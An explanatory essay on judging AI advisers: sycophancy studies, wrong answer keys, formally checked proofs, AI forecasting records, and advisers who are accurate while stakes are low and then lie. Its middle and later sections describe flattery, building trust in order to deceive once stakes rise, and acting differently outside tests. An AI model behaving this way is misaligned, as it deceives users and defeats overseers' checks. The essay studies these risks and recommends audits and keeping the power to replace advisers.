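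Experiments differ on how much harm AI flattery does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility in personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, from investing to charitable giving. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the participant's leaning than one against it. Yet people who used it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who had no chatbot, and did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon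 and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

This is probably because even a biased assistant told people things they hadn't considered. A more flattering version of the chatbot moved people away from their leanings less, but it still didn't make them more extreme than people without a chatbot. In a quarrel, though, an AI has usually heard only one side, so it may have little new information to offset the flattery.

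You can allow for flattery as you would for any other bias. Suppose an assistant agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 70% of the time when you are wrong. If you start 70% sure, its agreement should raise your confidence only to 75%, while its disagreement should lower it to 44%. This works only if you know the assistant is trying to please. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that even a perfect Bayesian will go wrong if they treat examples chosen to fit their theory as a fair sample. The simplest precaution is to ask the question without revealing what you think. You can also ask it again in a new conversation while claiming the opposite view, and see whether the answer changes to match.

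### When the answer key is wrong

An AI adviser's record can also look worse than it should because its graders made mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several of their physics problems. When they took these back to the experts who had written them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and all the disputed answers turned out to be right. Astra's only remaining failure was a problem that none of the five agents solved.

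The more accurate an adviser is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are errors by the grader. Suppose an answer key is right 95% of the time, its errors are independent of the adviser's, and two wrong answers never match. An adviser who is right 98% of the time will disagree with the key on 6.9% of questions and be right in 71% of those cases. An adviser who is right 60% of the time will be right in only 7% of its disagreements with the key. A key that was good enough for testing weak systems can therefore be too inaccurate for testing strong ones, and a user who counts every disagreement with an expert as the adviser's mistake will underrate the best advisers.

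Rechecking only the answers marked wrong biases the result in the adviser's favor, because it can raise the score but never lower it. A wrong answer that matches a mistaken key stays marked right. That would rarely happen by chance in these physics problems, because their numerical answers are hard to guess. But some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve them, so an agent's answer and the key could conceivably have contained the same error. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

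Even with a perfect answer key, this wouldn't be a record of physics research in general. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as demanding calculations with known methods, and they think human experts are still needed to decide which questions are worth asking.

### Answers you can check without trusting the adviser

An adviser's record hardly matters when you can easily check the answer yourself. If someone tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can multiply the two numbers to check, whether the answer came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess. An adviser who was right once in 100 attempts would still be useful if each attempt required almost no time or money and you could recognise the right one.

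Computer-checked proofs extend this to mathematics that few people could verify by hand. The adviser writes the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, for which OpenAI released a formal proof. People can accept that the theorem is true without trusting the agents, but they do have to trust the checking program, which many others use and test. They also have to read the theorem and its assumptions, because the program can't check whether the theorem states what they meant to ask.

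Most checks cover only part of an answer. Tests can show that a program works on the cases you tried, and opening a cited paper can show that it exists and supports the claim, but neither check would reveal what the adviser left out. Claims that something doesn't exist, such as a better treatment or a flaw in a contract, are especially hard to check because the adviser may have failed to find it. Rewording the request can help. Asking "Which clauses could cost me money?" instead of "Is this contract safe?" gets you a list of clauses you can read rather than a verdict you have to trust, though the list may be incomplete.

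### AI's record at forecasting

Forecasts can't be checked in advance, but a forecaster can build a public record that is hard to fake. By mid-2026, the best AI forecasters were close to the best human ones. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions on a leading forecasting website, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's system also beat every human entrant in a contest on financial questions. An extrapolation of the website's results put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July, compared with 36 for its top professional forecasters. AI was gaining about 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap around the end of the year.

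One contest is weak evidence about any particular system. Partway through the following summer's Cup, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's system had fallen to about 40th. If one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 on average, but the difference typically varies by 0.15 from question to question, you would need nearly 900 questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. An AI system can answer that many quickly, but you can't score its answers until the outcomes are known.

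Testing a system on past events avoids the wait, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found clusters of errors at the extremes that could be a sign of this for some questions.

The record also covers mostly questions that resolve within about a year, such as who will win an election, so it is much less informative about how a new technology will change society over decades. Some human forecasters with excellent records on world politics repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks.

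### Accurate until it matters

So far, the adviser's mistakes have been honest. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modeled an adviser who may have other aims. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the person being advised wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The adviser gives advice on a series of decisions, some more important than others, and knows the truth each time. After each decision, the person learns whether the advice was accurate.

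An enemy who lies gains something now but loses all influence later. An enemy therefore does better to be accurate and build trust while the stakes are low, then lie once a decision is important enough or few decisions remain. Mowshowitz's "One Time" describes the same idea.

Suppose you are 95% sure that your adviser is a friend, and they give you 20 accurate answers on trivial matters. If an enemy would have done the same, the likelihood ratio is 1 and you should still be 95% sure. Now suppose they give an accurate answer on a more important matter, where an enemy would have lied half the time. That answer doubles the odds that they are a friend and raises your confidence to 97%. A good record is therefore evidence of good intentions only to the extent that an enemy would have behaved differently. If an enemy would certainly lie about the next decision, and acting on a lie would be 50 times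 as bad as acting on the truth would be good, you would need to be 98% sure that the adviser is a friend before acting on their answer, and more accurate answers on trivial matters wouldn't raise your confidence to that level.

An AI adviser can fit this pattern without planning anything. A company could instruct its assistant to be impartial about small purchases and favour the company's products for large ones. Training could also produce a system whose aims differ from its users' in ways that ordinary questions never reveal.

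Tests before release may miss such differences, even without deceit. Developers keep the versions that score well, which favours whatever raises scores, including habits that help only on tests. Test questions also tend to be short and tidy, while real users are vague, leave out facts and argue back. If a system responds to any feature that distinguishes tests from real use, its behaviour may change when that feature is missing. A system with other aims would have a reason to look for such features. Testers can also seldom reproduce the highest stakes. They can't, for example, give a system control of a real power station as a test.

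It helps to check randomly chosen answers from real use, and to check more of them as the stakes rise. You can also reduce what an adviser could gain by lying if you split a large decision into smaller, reversible ones or get advice from a source with different interests.

### AI advice on large decisions

Some people hope that AI advisers will help with decisions much larger than a diagnosis or an investment. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* discusses an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors and progress becomes very rapid. If this is dangerous, he argues, advisers that reason well would warn of it. If people everywhere consulted such advisers, and knew that others were getting much the same advice, they could agree to avoid the danger. Governments might also reach stable agreements more easily if each understood the others'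 situation. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisers to favour a particular policy, because that would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

He also lists reasons for doubt. The advisers might flatter their users or reflect the interests of the companies that make them. Developers might falsely advertise their systems as truthful, and good judgement might take longer to build than raw ability. He assumes that the advisers will produce good answers, but concedes that it may be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise.

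That last objection seems the most serious. Decisions of this size are rare, and their results may take decades to appear, so there may never be a record of similar cases. An adviser with other aims would also wait for a decision like this before lying. Goldhaber wants the advisers to share a foundation that lets people trust one another's reasoning, but they may then share its mistakes too. If ten governments get the same advice from ten closely related models, the agreement could make a treaty easier to reach without making the advice much more likely to be right.

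An adviser who recommends a policy can also forecast what will happen in the next six months if a government adopts it, and can separate the factual claims behind the recommendation from the value judgements. People can then check the early forecasts and many of the facts, even if they can't check the conclusion.

Trusting an adviser's answers is also different from handing over the decision. A reliable answer about what a policy would do doesn't settle how much its effects matter or who should bear them. It also matters whether you can take the decision back. Suppose an adviser in charge of a decision has a 1% chance each year of going badly wrong and staying that way. If people can notice and replace the adviser after a year, they can expect about 0.3 bad years in the next 30, compared with about 4.2 if they can't. The adviser is equally reliable in both cases, so a record that justifies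 following its advice may not justify giving up the power to replace it.

One argument for delegation is that people already leave many decisions to engineers and other specialists without feeling that they have lost control. Another is that human overrides can make results worse, which experiments on reliance support, since people often reject correct answers from AI. But specialists can usually be replaced, and other people understand their work well enough to judge it. The right to overrule an AI adviser would mean little if nobody could still tell when to use it. One of Goldhaber's worries is that people will gradually lose their ability to decide. Anyone who delegates a decision to get better results therefore has a reason to keep some people in practice at making it.
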